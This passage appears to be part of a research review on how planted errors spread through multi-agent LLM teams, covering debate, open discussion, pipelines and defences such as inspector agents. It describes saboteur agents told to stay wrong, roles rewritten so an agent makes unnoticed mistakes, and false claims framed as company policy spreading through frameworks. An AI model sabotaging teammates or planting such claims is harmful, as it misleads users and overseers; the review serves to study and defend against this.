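By design, half the teams started with the right decision and half with the wrong one. After the debate, 23.7% of the teams that started right had switched to the wrong decision, while only 4.7% of those that started wrong had corrected theirs. The share of teams with the wrong decision rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. The pattern was similar for medicine, where that share reached 60.7%, and for code, where it reached 57.2%.

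Some of this imbalance may come from how Hu and colleagues chose the cases. Every sentence had already misled Luna, so a team that started right probably still had one member arguing for the wrong answer, while a team that started wrong could have had nobody arguing for the right one. The test therefore shows how debate handles an error that the whole team is exposed to, but not how the same team would treat an error from one member.

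### Judges that only read the debate

The agent that makes the final decision does not have to take part in the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements about little-known technologies. One statement was true and the other false, and neither debater could change sides. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and the human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Human judges count as an outside check even without special expertise, so only the results from AI judges apply to groups without an outside check.

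Those results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that could be due to chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had much less room to improve than the humans did.

In another test, Carro and colleagues instructed half of the AI judges to hold a false general belief about the topic, so that the judges started near 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved by 10 points and GPT-4o by 7, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. This is closer to the human test but still not equivalent, because a model that keeps its false belief may be following its instructions, while a person is free to drop theirs.

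In further tests, the AI judges discussed the debate among themselves before deciding. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Forcing the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of identical judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Judges in the minority were also more likely to move towards the right answer than away from it. However, the judges in the mixed panels had invented personal backgrounds, such as demographic details, which the identical judges lacked. The benefit could have come from those backgrounds, from the variety of models, or from particular models that were better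 at revising their answers.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how many groups start wrong. Debate changes the share of groups with the right answer by

w × r − (1 − w) × h

Here w is the share of groups that start wrong, r is the share of those that recover, and h is the share of right groups that turn wrong. Debate helps only if w is greater than h ÷ (h + r). The table applies this to the two experiments that controlled the starting answers, counting a group with two wrong agents as wrong.

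| Experiment | Right groups that turned wrong (h) | Wrong groups that recovered (r) | Debate helps if more than this share start wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura and colleagues, fixed order | 31.3% | 37.2% | 46% |
| Kimura and colleagues, most urgent speaks | 26.2% | 43.7% | 37% |
| Kimura and colleagues, interruptions | 20.8% | 49.5% | 30% |
| Hu and colleagues, shared sentence | 23.7% | 4.7% | 83% |

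Groups in the two experiments lost right answers at similar rates, but wrong groups recovered at different rates. In the experiment by Kimura and colleagues, every wrong group included an agent with the right answer and a reason for it, and the model often changed its answer on the questions used. In the teams studied by Hu and colleagues, every agent had read the misleading sentence, and some teams may have had no member with the right answer. The models and subjects also differed, so the shared sentence may not explain all of the difference in recovery.

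Debate usually beat the matched vote even when Becker and colleagues gave all three agents a false passage. They had selected passages that were unusually effective at misleading agents, so many of these groups probably started with the wrong answer, and debate could do them little harm. Agents could also sometimes use their own knowledge to reject a passage. When only one agent was misinformed, most groups started with the right answer, and debate could do more harm than good.

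The results also depend on whether the agent with the planted error can change its answer. In the debates with interruptions, about 40% of the agents that started wrong ended with the right answer. But the saboteurs in the experiment by Nilayam and colleagues had instructions to stay wrong. With one of them present, the accuracy of the honest Llama-3.1-70B agents fell from 43.7% to 34.2%, then to 24.4% and 21.6%, and didn't recover in the last round.

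A group without an answer key can't tell whether it started with the right answer, so it can only go by how often similar groups are wrong on similar questions. If such groups are usually right, these experiments favour a vote without discussion, even when one member may have read something false.

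## Open-ended discussions with a false claim in them

A group can vote instead of debating only if it has a list of answers to choose from and each member knows enough to choose alone. Many groups meet neither condition. For example, three agents writing a company's history or discussing whether a council was right to close a school have no multiple-choice answers for a program to score, and each agent may know things that the others don't.

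A planted error is harder to study in an open discussion than in a quiz. In most quizzes, every agent has the same question, and the experimenter can repeat it in each round. In an open discussion, a true fact may last only as long as agents keep mentioning it. A group can end up believing something false because someone introduced a false claim, because agents stopped mentioning the facts against it, or for both reasons. An experimenter who looks only at the group's conclusion can't tell which happened.

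### Counting facts instead of answers

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, dealt with this problem by tracking individual facts. GPT-5 turned each of 1,044 news articles on disputed issues into a yes-or-no question and a list of about 16 short factual statements. It marked about half of these facts as critical, meaning that leaving them out could change how someone understood or answered the question. These labels are only moderately reliable. When people picked the critical fact from a pair, they agreed with GPT-5's label about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

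GPT-5 then divided the facts among four partly overlapping sheets of about five facts each. Every agent received one sheet and a starting position, yes or no, and wrote a post that had to mention everything on its sheet. For three more rounds, the agents read one another's posts and rewrote their own as a single paragraph, with instructions to keep as many of their facts as possible. After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts the posts still contained.

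The most useful measure is the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentions. The researchers also score each agent separately, dividing the number of facts that are both on its sheet and in its post by the number that are in either. This score falls when an agent adds a fact it learned from its peers. In one example, from a second set of 710 personal dilemmas, the agents discuss whether a woman would be wrong to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport before a holiday. One agent started with six facts, kept two of them and picked up one from its peers. It scored 2/7, or 29%, but would have scored 33% without the new fact.

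### How true facts drop out

The table shows the share of critical facts from the news articles that remained somewhere in the group when all agents could read each other's posts.

| Model | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.9% | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 99.8% | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |

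Repeated rewriting explains only part of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their posts three times without reading anyone else's, the share of critical facts the group kept fell by 19.2 percentage points, compared with 67.8 points in a discussion.

The facts that disappeared tended to be more specific than those that survived. In the passport example, the agent's first post said that the passport had expired in May 2018 and that the couple had argued about it. Its last post left out the passport and mentioned only "numerous reminders" and a trip that mattered to both of them. When GPT-5 rated the facts from 1 (very specific) to 5 (very abstract), those that survived averaged 2.73 and those that disappeared 2.33.

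The experiment's design makes these losses hard to reverse. According to the printed prompts, after the first post an agent sees its own previous post and those of its peers, but not its fact sheet. Once a fact is missing from all the posts, no agent can restore it unless the model remembers the news story from training. This is close to the condition in Shin's mathematical argument, in which each round depends only on the one before. Groups that keep their source material in view might lose much less. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared record of the evidence but don't test one. Such a record could preserve a planted error along with the true facts.

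The losses also depend on how briefly a model tends to write. Asked for a short description of a news story, GPT-4.1 used 87 words on average, Qwen3.5 used 133 and Gemini 3 used 146. A group that mixed the three models kept 59.8% of the critical facts, which the researchers take as a sign that diversity slows the loss. But groups of only Gemini or only Qwen agents kept more. The mixed group may have done better than GPT-4.1 alone because some of its members wrote more.

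A group can also mislead its readers using only true facts. GPT-5 judged that the facts the group still had would give a seriously wrong picture of the story in 33.9% of the news cases after the first round and 58.4% by the third. It is less clear how often lost facts lead to wrong conclusions. GPT-4.1 groups got 19.2% of dilemmas wrong in a test limited to those that had a near-unanimous human verdict and that a single model judged correctly when it had the full story. If the agents began with assigned positions, as in the main experiment, some of these errors may have come from those positions rather than from lost facts.

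### One agent with misinformation

In a further test, GPT-5 wrote a plausible piece of misinformation based on each news article. One agent received it as evidence, along with a starting position opposite to that of all the other agents. The others had true but partial fact sheets. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 and could read every post. Wan and colleagues call the misinformed agent malicious, but they don't describe any instruction to deceive, so it resembles the agents in other experiments that sincerely pass on a false claim.

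The misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, and 37.4% of the honest agents included it in their own conclusions. When it entered a discussion early, only 12.6% of final outputs were free of it.

When agents drop facts from a text, they are less likely to correct a false claim, because they need something that conflicts with it. If the next draft of the company history shortens the fifth-anniversary party in 2021 to "the company celebrated its anniversary", the agents no longer have a reason to doubt the false founding year of 2015.

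The table above gives a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. An agent writing in round 3 reads the posts from round 2, which in GPT-4.1 groups contained 43.5% of the critical facts. If the fact that refutes the false claim is kept as often as the others, the agent will see it less than half the time. If refuting the claim takes two facts, and they are lost independently, the agent will see both about 19% of the time (0.435²).

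The misinformed agent seems to have sped up the loss of critical facts. After three rounds, the honest agents' posts contained only 19.3% of them, which the researchers compare with 46.5% in groups without that agent, a difference of 27 points. However, 46.5% is also their main result for the personal dilemmas, and their main result for news is 32.2%. Unless they ran separate groups without the misinformed agent for this test, the difference was probably nearer 13 points.

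The 58.9% figure may also be too high. The judge model flagged any post that contained or supported the misinformation, even in part, so it could mistake a rejection for an adoption, like the judge in the holiday-planning experiment. Some groups that openly rejected the claim may therefore not have counted as recovered. The judge could also flag a post that repeated only the true details GPT-5 had built the falsehood around. The researchers don't report how often the judge flagged posts from groups that had never received the misinformation, so the size of the problem is unknown.

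The misinformation wasn't too subtle for GPT-4.1, which recognised every false post when it was given the complete article and asked to check a post for misinformation. The honest agents had neither the complete article nor that request. Wan and colleagues don't say how often GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged true posts in this check, so its perfect score could partly come from a tendency to call posts false.

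### New arguments for the same claim

An open discussion can look as if it is correcting an error when the agents are only finding new ways to defend it. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) tested whether more varied replies are a sign that agents are changing their minds. Five copies of one model discussed a false premise, such as the claim that eating only lemons can cure all cancers, as though it were settled. The system added an authoritative correction at turn 4, and the discussion ended when the group accepted the correction or after ten turns in total.

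That correction is external verification, so the results don't measure whether agents correct errors unaided. They are still useful for judging whether variety in a discussion is a good sign.

In some runs, a prompt told the agents that they were agreeing too quickly and that each of them had to find a different flaw in the consensus. One version sent this prompt when the replies became unusually similar, and another sent it at random. To measure similarity, Arman used a separate model that converts text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together:

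similarity = 1 ÷ (average squared distance of the five replies from their midpoint)

A tiny constant prevents division by zero. The table shows how often groups accepted the correction. Each figure covers 310 discussions, ten for each of 31 false premises.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No request for dissent | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Dissent requested at random | 57.4% | 27.1% |
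| Dissent requested when replies were similar | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Fixed roles, including a sceptic | 35.8% | not tested |

Replies from both models became more varied after the prompt, but only GPT-4o-mini recovered more often. Some of the extra variety would probably have appeared anyway, since the system sent the prompt when replies were unusually similar. Arman then used a judge model to sort 160 replies that followed a request for dissent. Among the Gemini replies, 94% defended the false premise in a new way and 2% conceded that it was wrong. Among the GPT-4o-mini replies, 24% defended it in a new way and 49% conceded. In the lemon discussion, the Gemini agents disagreed about whether the cure worked through alkalinity, acidity or the way cells break down their own parts, but all concluded that it worked.

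Similarity was also a poor indicator of whether a group was right. After the correction, its correlation with how strongly the group rejected the false premise ranged from −0.23 to +0.13 across the tested conditions. A stability score avoids this particular mistake because it compares the agents' positions rather than their wording.

Even GPT-4o-mini's improvement may have been short-lived. Arman counted a group as recovered if it accepted the correction in a single turn. Two judges re-scored one discussion of each premise, requiring acceptance in two consecutive turns. By this stricter rule, the improvement was only from 12 to 13 recoveries out of 31 according to one judge, and from 7 to 10 according to the other. These samples are too small to show whether the improvement lasted.

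Both models very likely know that lemons don't cure cancer. The Gemini agents may have kept defending the claim because the prompt had made it the topic. If so, the experiment measures how strongly they follow a prompt's framing more than what they believe. But agents writing a report from a faulty brief would face the same problem, and the reader would still get the false claim.

### When only one agent has the deciding fact

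Groups can also reach a false conclusion when no agent has any false information. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone has point to the wrong choice, while facts that only one member has reveal the right one. According to a 2012 meta-analysis of experiments with people, cited in *Consilience* (2026), groups talked much more about the facts everyone had than about those only one member had. They were also much less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

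*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts this design to AI agents and compares the group's answer after discussion to the answer of a single agent that has all the facts from the start. If the single agent succeeds and the group fails, the failure comes from how the agents share and use information, not from the difficulty of the question.

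Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran such a test for its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Over 400 discussions per model, a majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents and 17 to 36% of the time in groups of the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

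If a two-two tie counts as a failure, four agents that each tossed a coin would reach a majority for the right option 31% of the time (5 of the 16 possible outcomes). These scores should therefore be compared with 31% rather than 50%, even though there were only two options. Most of the models did about as well as coin tossing or worse, on questions they could answer almost perfectly alone.

Anthropic reports only the final votes, so it isn't clear whether the agents failed to mention their private facts or mentioned them and were ignored. The remedy depends on which happened. A rule that everyone lists their facts before anyone states a preference could get quiet agents to share what they know, but it won't help if their peers hear the facts and dismiss them.

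Other research suggests that agents do dismiss each other's views. According to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026), researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams of agents tend to average an expert's view with everyone else's, even when they know who the expert is, and that the problem gets worse as teams grow. Infobae also describes a study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS in which some agents raised ethical concerns about simulated business tasks. Agents that weren't considering ethics ignored their messages or left them out of later conversations.

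### Resisting false claims and hearing correct dissent

An agent that trusts its peers less should adopt fewer planted errors, but it may also reject the one fact that would have corrected the group. Anthropic's second experiment tested whether an agent could learn whom to distrust. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a scout might lie. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict a true report.

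Newer models generally lost less accuracy as the scout lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 85% on the route decisions, while the Sonnet models, a smaller line of Claude models, fell to 62%.

Anthropic argues that scepticism and trust have to be balanced, so making agents more sceptical across the board would fix one problem and worsen the other. It doesn't report any experiment that made agents more sceptical. Its results also suggest the trade-off isn't fixed, since Mythos 5 did well both at resisting the lying scout and at using facts that only one agent had.

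A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose an agent hears 100 claims, each from only one peer, and 90 are true and 10 are false. If it becomes more sceptical and rejects 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones, it avoids 8 errors but loses 18 facts. That is worthwhile only if an error does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a lost fact. Rejecting 95% of the false claims and half of the true ones would avoid only 1.5 more errors and lose another 27 facts. An agent with better judgement might reject the same 80% of the false claims but only 5% of the true ones, losing 4.5 facts instead of 18. The prompts in the single-model experiments mostly changed how sceptical agents were, rather than how well they told true claims from false ones.

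The closest experiments on groups don't suggest that a sceptical personality is enough. When Wan and colleagues told agents to keep their original views unless the evidence against them was overwhelming, the agents disagreed for longer but kept hardly any more facts. That test had no planted error, so it doesn't show whether stubborn agents would have resisted one. In Arman's experiment, the fixed roles that lowered recovery included a sceptic and four others, so the sceptic may not have been responsible.

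Anthropic's two tests also require different kinds of caution. The lying scout contradicts other scouts who report on the same thing, whereas the deciding fact in a hidden-profile task is usually one that nobody else has mentioned. An agent could pass both tests by doubting reports that conflict with several others and accepting new information that conflicts with none. But that policy would fail if an agent planted a false claim about something only it had seen, because the other agents couldn't distinguish the claim from a deciding fact shared by an honest peer.

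Giving agents overlapping information makes such claims easier to check, but the group can then hold fewer facts. Four agents with five facts each can hold 20 different facts if nothing overlaps. If two agents hold each fact, the group has only 10, and when one of them lies, the other can contradict it, but the rest of the group can't tell which of the two is wrong. If three agents hold each fact, two honest agents can outvote a liar, but the group can hold only six facts.

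## Teams and chains that divide the work

In a debate, every agent answers the same question, so an honest agent can compare the planted error with its own answer. When a team divides the work, each agent has a different job and often has no answer of its own to compare. The simplest case is a pipeline, where agents work in a fixed order and each builds on the previous agent's output. An agent told to summarise some figures has no reason to check whether they are right and may be unable to.

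Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, illustrate this with four agents that write a financial report. The first gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates that costs rose by 8.3% in a year, and the third attributes the rise to supply problems. The fourth checks the report for consistency and approves it. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before, so on the example's own figures, costs fell by 4% to the correct $63.1 billion. Correcting the original number would leave the growth rate and the explanation wrong.

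### One faulty agent in six systems

In their 2025 resilience experiments, Huang and colleagues compared ways of organising a team by making one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, run on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In a linear system, messages travel one way along a line of agents. In a flat system, agents exchange messages as equals. A hierarchical system has both kinds of link, with one agent above others that also talk among themselves.

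| Structure | System | Number of agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | Assistant | "User" (also an AI agent) |
| Flat | SPP | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| Hierarchical | MAD | 3 | Debater | Judge |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | 4 | Solver | Critic |

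The teams worked on 164 programming problems, 50 maths problems with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. Each task had a score from 0 to 100.

AutoTransform is one of two methods the researchers used to plant errors. A language model reads an agent's role description and works out what the agent is supposed to do. It then lists ways the agent could go wrong without the other agents noticing, and rewrites the role to include these while keeping the agent's normal duties. The agent then makes up its own mistakes.

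AutoInject edits the agent's messages without changing its role, which lets the experimenter control the amount of error. One setting is the share of the agent's messages that contain errors (100% by default), and the other is the share of lines or sentences altered in each of those messages (20% by default). With the default settings, if the faulty coder sends a 20-line program, AutoInject rewrites four lines.

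With GPT-3.5, AutoTransform lowered scores by an average of 11.4 points and AutoInject by 12.1. With GPT-4o, the drops were 18.2 and 11.3 points. The researchers explain that GPT-3.5 agents tended to lose track of their instructions to make mistakes, especially when another agent asked for a correction, whereas GPT-4o agents followed them. The stronger model was therefore better at sabotage, and the honest agents running on it didn't make up for the difference.

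### Which structures lost the most

With a faulty agent, hierarchical systems lost 5.5% on average, flat systems 10.5% and linear systems 23.7%. Teams with no faulty agent scored about 5 points more than a single agent (4.8 with GPT-3.5 and 5.3 with GPT-4o), so one faulty member could cancel the whole advantage of a team, even in a hierarchical system.

The paper's abstract and results give the 5.5% drop for hierarchical systems, but its conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of planting errors. These average 10.65%, so they can't be the 5.5% figure split by method. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The conclusion may use relative changes instead of percentage points, or figures from an earlier analysis. It still ranks the hierarchical structure as the most resilient.

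The comparison is also unbalanced because Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming task. Planted errors lowered programming scores by 22.6 points on average, compared with 9.9 for maths, 5.4 for comparing answers and 4.7 for translation. If every system had done every task, averaging the drops over the three structures would give the same result as averaging them over the four tasks. The published figures give 13.3 points over structures and 10.6 over tasks. The extra weight on programming probably exaggerates the losses of the linear and flat systems compared with the hierarchical ones. It doesn't explain why linear systems did worse than flat ones, since each of those groups includes one system that did only programming.

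Huang and colleagues attribute the protection against errors to the agent at the top of the hierarchy, which sees several versions of the answer from agents doing the same work. In MAD, for example, a judge oversees a debate between two agents. If Huang and colleagues are right, the protection comes from doing the work more than once. A manager that gives each worker a different job would have no competing answers to compare, and might protect the team much less.

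Programming scores fell further when the researchers used AutoTransform to make the agents that assign the work faulty than when they did the same to the agents that carry it out. Camel scored 25.3 with a faulty "user" and 29.3 with a faulty assistant, while MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. Each gap amounts to only seven or eight of the 164 problems, so it could be partly chance, but the direction makes sense because an assistant whose job is to follow instructions is poorly placed to notice that they are wrong.

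### Who reads the carrier's messages

The poor results of linear teams seem to conflict with another experiment. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, connected six GPT-4o-mini agents in five different networks and instructed one of them to argue for wrong answers over ten rounds. On 153 true-or-false statements, the chain did best. The accuracy of its honest agents fell from 93.5% to 84.2%, while in a star, where one agent is linked to all the others, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 66.8%.

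The chain in *NetSafe* has little in common with a pipeline. Its six agents debate the same question, each keeping its own answer and exchanging messages only with its neighbours, so distance from the agent carrying the error offers protection. Distance doesn't protect agents in a pipeline, because later agents can only work with what earlier ones pass on.

Yu and colleagues conclude that networks with more connections are more vulnerable, but the network in which every agent read every other finished at 80.4%, ahead of a ring (78.2%) and a tree (75.0%) with far fewer links. The carrier's position may explain more than the number of connections. Their published measure of the carrier's centrality fits a carrier at one end of the chain and at the hub of the star, and it also fits a star whose five outer agents formed a ring. Each honest agent in that star would then have read three peers,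 including the carrier. In the fully connected network, each read five peers, and in the chain only one honest agent read the carrier.

The choice of network made less difference when the agents could calculate the answer. On 113 school maths problems, all five networks finished between 83.0% and 85.8%, with the fully connected one highest. These results compare the last round with the agents' first answers, which can understate the harm because debate without a carrier might have raised the score. The fully connected network finished at 89.4% on the maths problems without a carrier, 3.5 points higher than with one.

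*From Spark to Fire* extended the comparison to six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents. The researchers added a plausible but outdated notice about where the project's data was stored to one agent's system instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end of every run, even in teams with a reviewer. In LangChain, where the agents formed a chain, an average of 89.2% had adopted it. The way agents were connected mostly affected how fast the error spread. It moved one agent at a time along the chains, spread to the whole team once the hub of a star adopted it, and reached every agent within three messages when all agents shared one conversation.

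Where the error started mattered much more than the shape of the network. In the two star-shaped frameworks, putting the notice in the hub's instructions led to 100% adoption, while putting it in a worker's instructions led to 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The worker figures are surprisingly low for four-agent teams, because one worker adopting the error alone would already make 25%. If the rates include the worker given the notice, that worker often didn't pass on the error, perhaps because the hub never called on it. The gap would then reflect both the hub's influence over its team and a worker's smaller chance to speak.

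Total adoption also depended on the error being in an agent's instructions. When the researchers instead inserted a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it reached the final result in 0 to 12% of runs, apart from 46.7% for MetaGPT on maths tasks. When they presented the claim as company policy or a security warning, it reached the final result in 77 to 100% of runs in five frameworks, but only 32 to 52% in CrewAI. LangGraph was among the worst, although it has the same star shape as CrewAI. Knowing which agents talk to each other is therefore a poor guide to a team's resilience without also knowing how they treat claims that sound authoritative.

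### From a number to a finished report

Singh and Pawar tracked individual errors through a pipeline of four agents to see whether the errors became harder to detect. The Researcher extracted figures from company filings, the Analyst calculated changes and ratios, the Writer turned these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and the Reviewer checked the text for consistency. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, and only the Researcher saw the filings. A program altered 346 numbers in the Researcher's output across 140 questions, changing amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

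GPT-4o then flagged suspicious claims in the text from each stage, without an answer key. It caught 72.0% of the planted errors in the Researcher's text, 60.4% in the Analyst's, 53.2% in the Writer's and 50.9% in the Reviewer's. Singh and Pawar describe an error as passing through four states. It starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible.

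GPT-4o may have missed some errors because the Writer had already left out the planted numbers. In a second version of the pipeline, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no checks, 92.2% of the planted numbers were still present in the Analyst's text, but only 65.9% in the Writer's. The share still present fell by 26 points at this step, while the share that GPT-4o flagged fell by only 7. The two versions used different models, so the figures can't be combined exactly, but the numbers that remained may have been no harder to spot in prose. However, a false growth rate can stay in the report after the number behind it is gone, and that kind of error is harder to spot.

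The researchers added checks to the Gemini pipeline to estimate the chance that an error would go undetected at each handoff. After each of the first three agents, a program compared the numbers with reference data and passed any correction to the next agent. This is external verification, so the results show how a team performs when its work is checked against correct answers.

| Handoff | Change in the error | Caught, out of all 346 | Escaped, as published | Number still in the text | Caught, out of those still there |
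|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | Raw fact to calculation | 75.4% | 24.6% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst to Writer | Calculation to narrative | 51.7% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer to Reviewer | Narrative to invisible | 10.7% | 89.3% | 24.6% | 43% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are in a narrative. But their escape rates use all 346 errors as the denominator, including those that had disappeared before the check. The last column instead shows the errors caught as a share of the planted numbers still in the text. By this estimate, checking the Writer's prose caught 43% of the remaining errors, compared with 78% at the start. Checking early still seems to help, but the decline is much less steep than in their escape rates.

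The same problem affects their formula for a whole pipeline, which multiplies the three escape rates:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one describes the errors that got past the earlier checks. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. The later checks mostly caught the same errors again, often because the next agent had kept the wrong number despite the correction.

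With the checks in place, 16.2% of the planted numbers reached the final report, compared with 60.7% without them. A single check at the end let 58.4% through, and the researchers conclude that timing matters more than method. However, no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it reported. A fairer comparison would send the report back for revision. The early checks caught 266 errors, but in 87 of those cases the wrong number disappeared and the right one never replaced it. Reports with early checks also had a lower average quality rating, at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for reports checked only at the end.

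The unchecked pipeline is the more relevant test of correction without outside help. The planted number was missing from 39.3% of its final reports, but most of that loss came at the Writer's stage, where an agent can drop a number just to save space. The Reviewer, whose job was to catch mistakes, lowered the share of reports containing the number only from 65.9% to 60.7%.

A better reviewer placed earlier could probably catch more errors. When Singh and Pawar gave the Researcher's text to different models without an answer key, Llama-3-70B caught 51.4% of the errors, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B caught 87.0%. The models caught more of the false percentages than of the false dollar amounts, since a cost that is wrong by 15% can still look reasonable. These rates count only the planted errors, so a model that flagged more claims, whether right or wrong, would also score higher.

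### Chains in which agents can see all the earlier work

Later agents depend less on the one before them if they also receive the original question and every earlier answer. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 such chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into single claims and matched each claim with the most similar one in the next agent's answer.

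Across all handoffs, corrections were much more common than harmful changes. The next agent corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims and made another 19.4% less wrong. It left 21.3% as false as before, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. In a further 3.8% of cases it spoiled or removed a claim that had been true, and it changed the meaning of the remaining 1.6%.

The models had made these errors themselves. The design also included chains with planted errors, but the results don't show them separately, so the 35.2% isn't a recovery rate for planted errors. It also comes from chains in which every agent tried to improve an answer to the same question. An agent in the financial pipeline had a different job and much less information to work with.

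*Hallucination Cascade* mainly uses a score from 0 to 1 that combines each claim's similarity to reference facts with a judge model's assessment. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, which Jamshidi and colleagues interpret as the chain suppressing hallucinations. But the published averages show that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. For example, Llama's overall average matches the third-position average to six decimal places. The score could therefore have fallen because Llama's answers get lower scores whatever their position in the chain.

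A further test with the models in different orders suggests this is part of the explanation. Chains ending with Llama had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while chains ending with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338. Even so, GPT-5.3 did better at the end of a chain than at the start, where it averaged 0.418. Seeing earlier answers therefore seems to have helped, but less than the main result implies.

Factual accuracy, however, fell from 78.9% for the first agent to 76.9% for the third. The agents were removing some true claims along with the false ones, as GPT-4.1 agents did when they rewrote one another's posts about the news. A chain can lower its hallucination score just by cutting claims, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer that could be wrong.

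### When a planted error raises the score

Some teams did better with a planted error than without one. The largest gain was 12.1%, for MAD with GPT-3.5 on the task of comparing chatbot answers. Huang and colleagues compared each team with a clean run of the same system. The GPT-4o-mini saboteur experiment had no such comparison.

One of the researchers' two explanations is that an obvious error makes the team check its work. In one Camel conversation, an agent had written a program for Fibonacci numbers that gave the first number as 0 instead of 1. AutoInject added another mistake just below. The second agent noticed only the planted mistake and asked for a correction, but the first agent fixed both when it rewrote the code.

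Their other explanation is that a planted error can restart a debate that has become repetitive. Copies of one model often make the same points, and a strange claim gives them something new to discuss. This could explain why scores rose in ten combinations of system, task and model with AutoInject but in only one with AutoTransform. With AutoTransform, the faulty agent produces its own errors, which resemble what the model would write anyway.

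Chance could also explain many of the gains. Eight of the ten gains with AutoInject were in translation or comparing answers. Four systems did both tasks on two models each, so scores rose in half of the 16 combinations. Random variation would produce about that many gains even if the planted errors had no effect. The largest gain in programming, 4.2%, was about seven problems out of 164.

There is better evidence that obvious errors do less harm than subtle ones. In the programming task with GPT-3.5, altering 60% of the lines in a message instead of 40% raised the scores of three systems, because the other agents noticed the damage and asked for a correction. Syntax errors also did less harm than code that ran but did the wrong thing, such as starting a loop at 1 instead of 0.

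The text around an error can also hide it. In one case, an agent spotted a faulty line when the code had no comments, but approved the same line when the code included a false comment that the bug was fixed. The researchers report that such comments could mislead all six systems.

With planted errors, Camel's agents talked longer on the problems they failed than on those they solved, averaging 11.6 rounds compared with 8.9. A long discussion about a piece of code may therefore be a sign that the team is stuck.

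### Giving agents the job of checking

If agents pass on errors because checking isn't their job, assigning that job should help. Huang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first, the Challenger, changes every agent's role so that it can question the messages it receives. The second, the Inspector, is an extra agent that reads all messages between the others and corrects any errors before the messages arrive.

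The table shows the programming scores of the three-agent Self-collaboration team. The team probably ran on GPT-3.5, which the researchers used for most of their follow-up tests.

| Defence | Clean run | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The paper's abstract says that the defences recovered up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents. The figure is actually the share of the lost score that the team regained with both defences under AutoTransform:

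(75.0 − 43.3) ÷ (76.2 − 43.3) = 31.7 ÷ 32.9 = 96.4%.

Under AutoInject, the same calculation gives 93.2%. A team could regain this much of its score without finding 96.4% of the planted errors, because some errors may not affect whether a program passes its tests.

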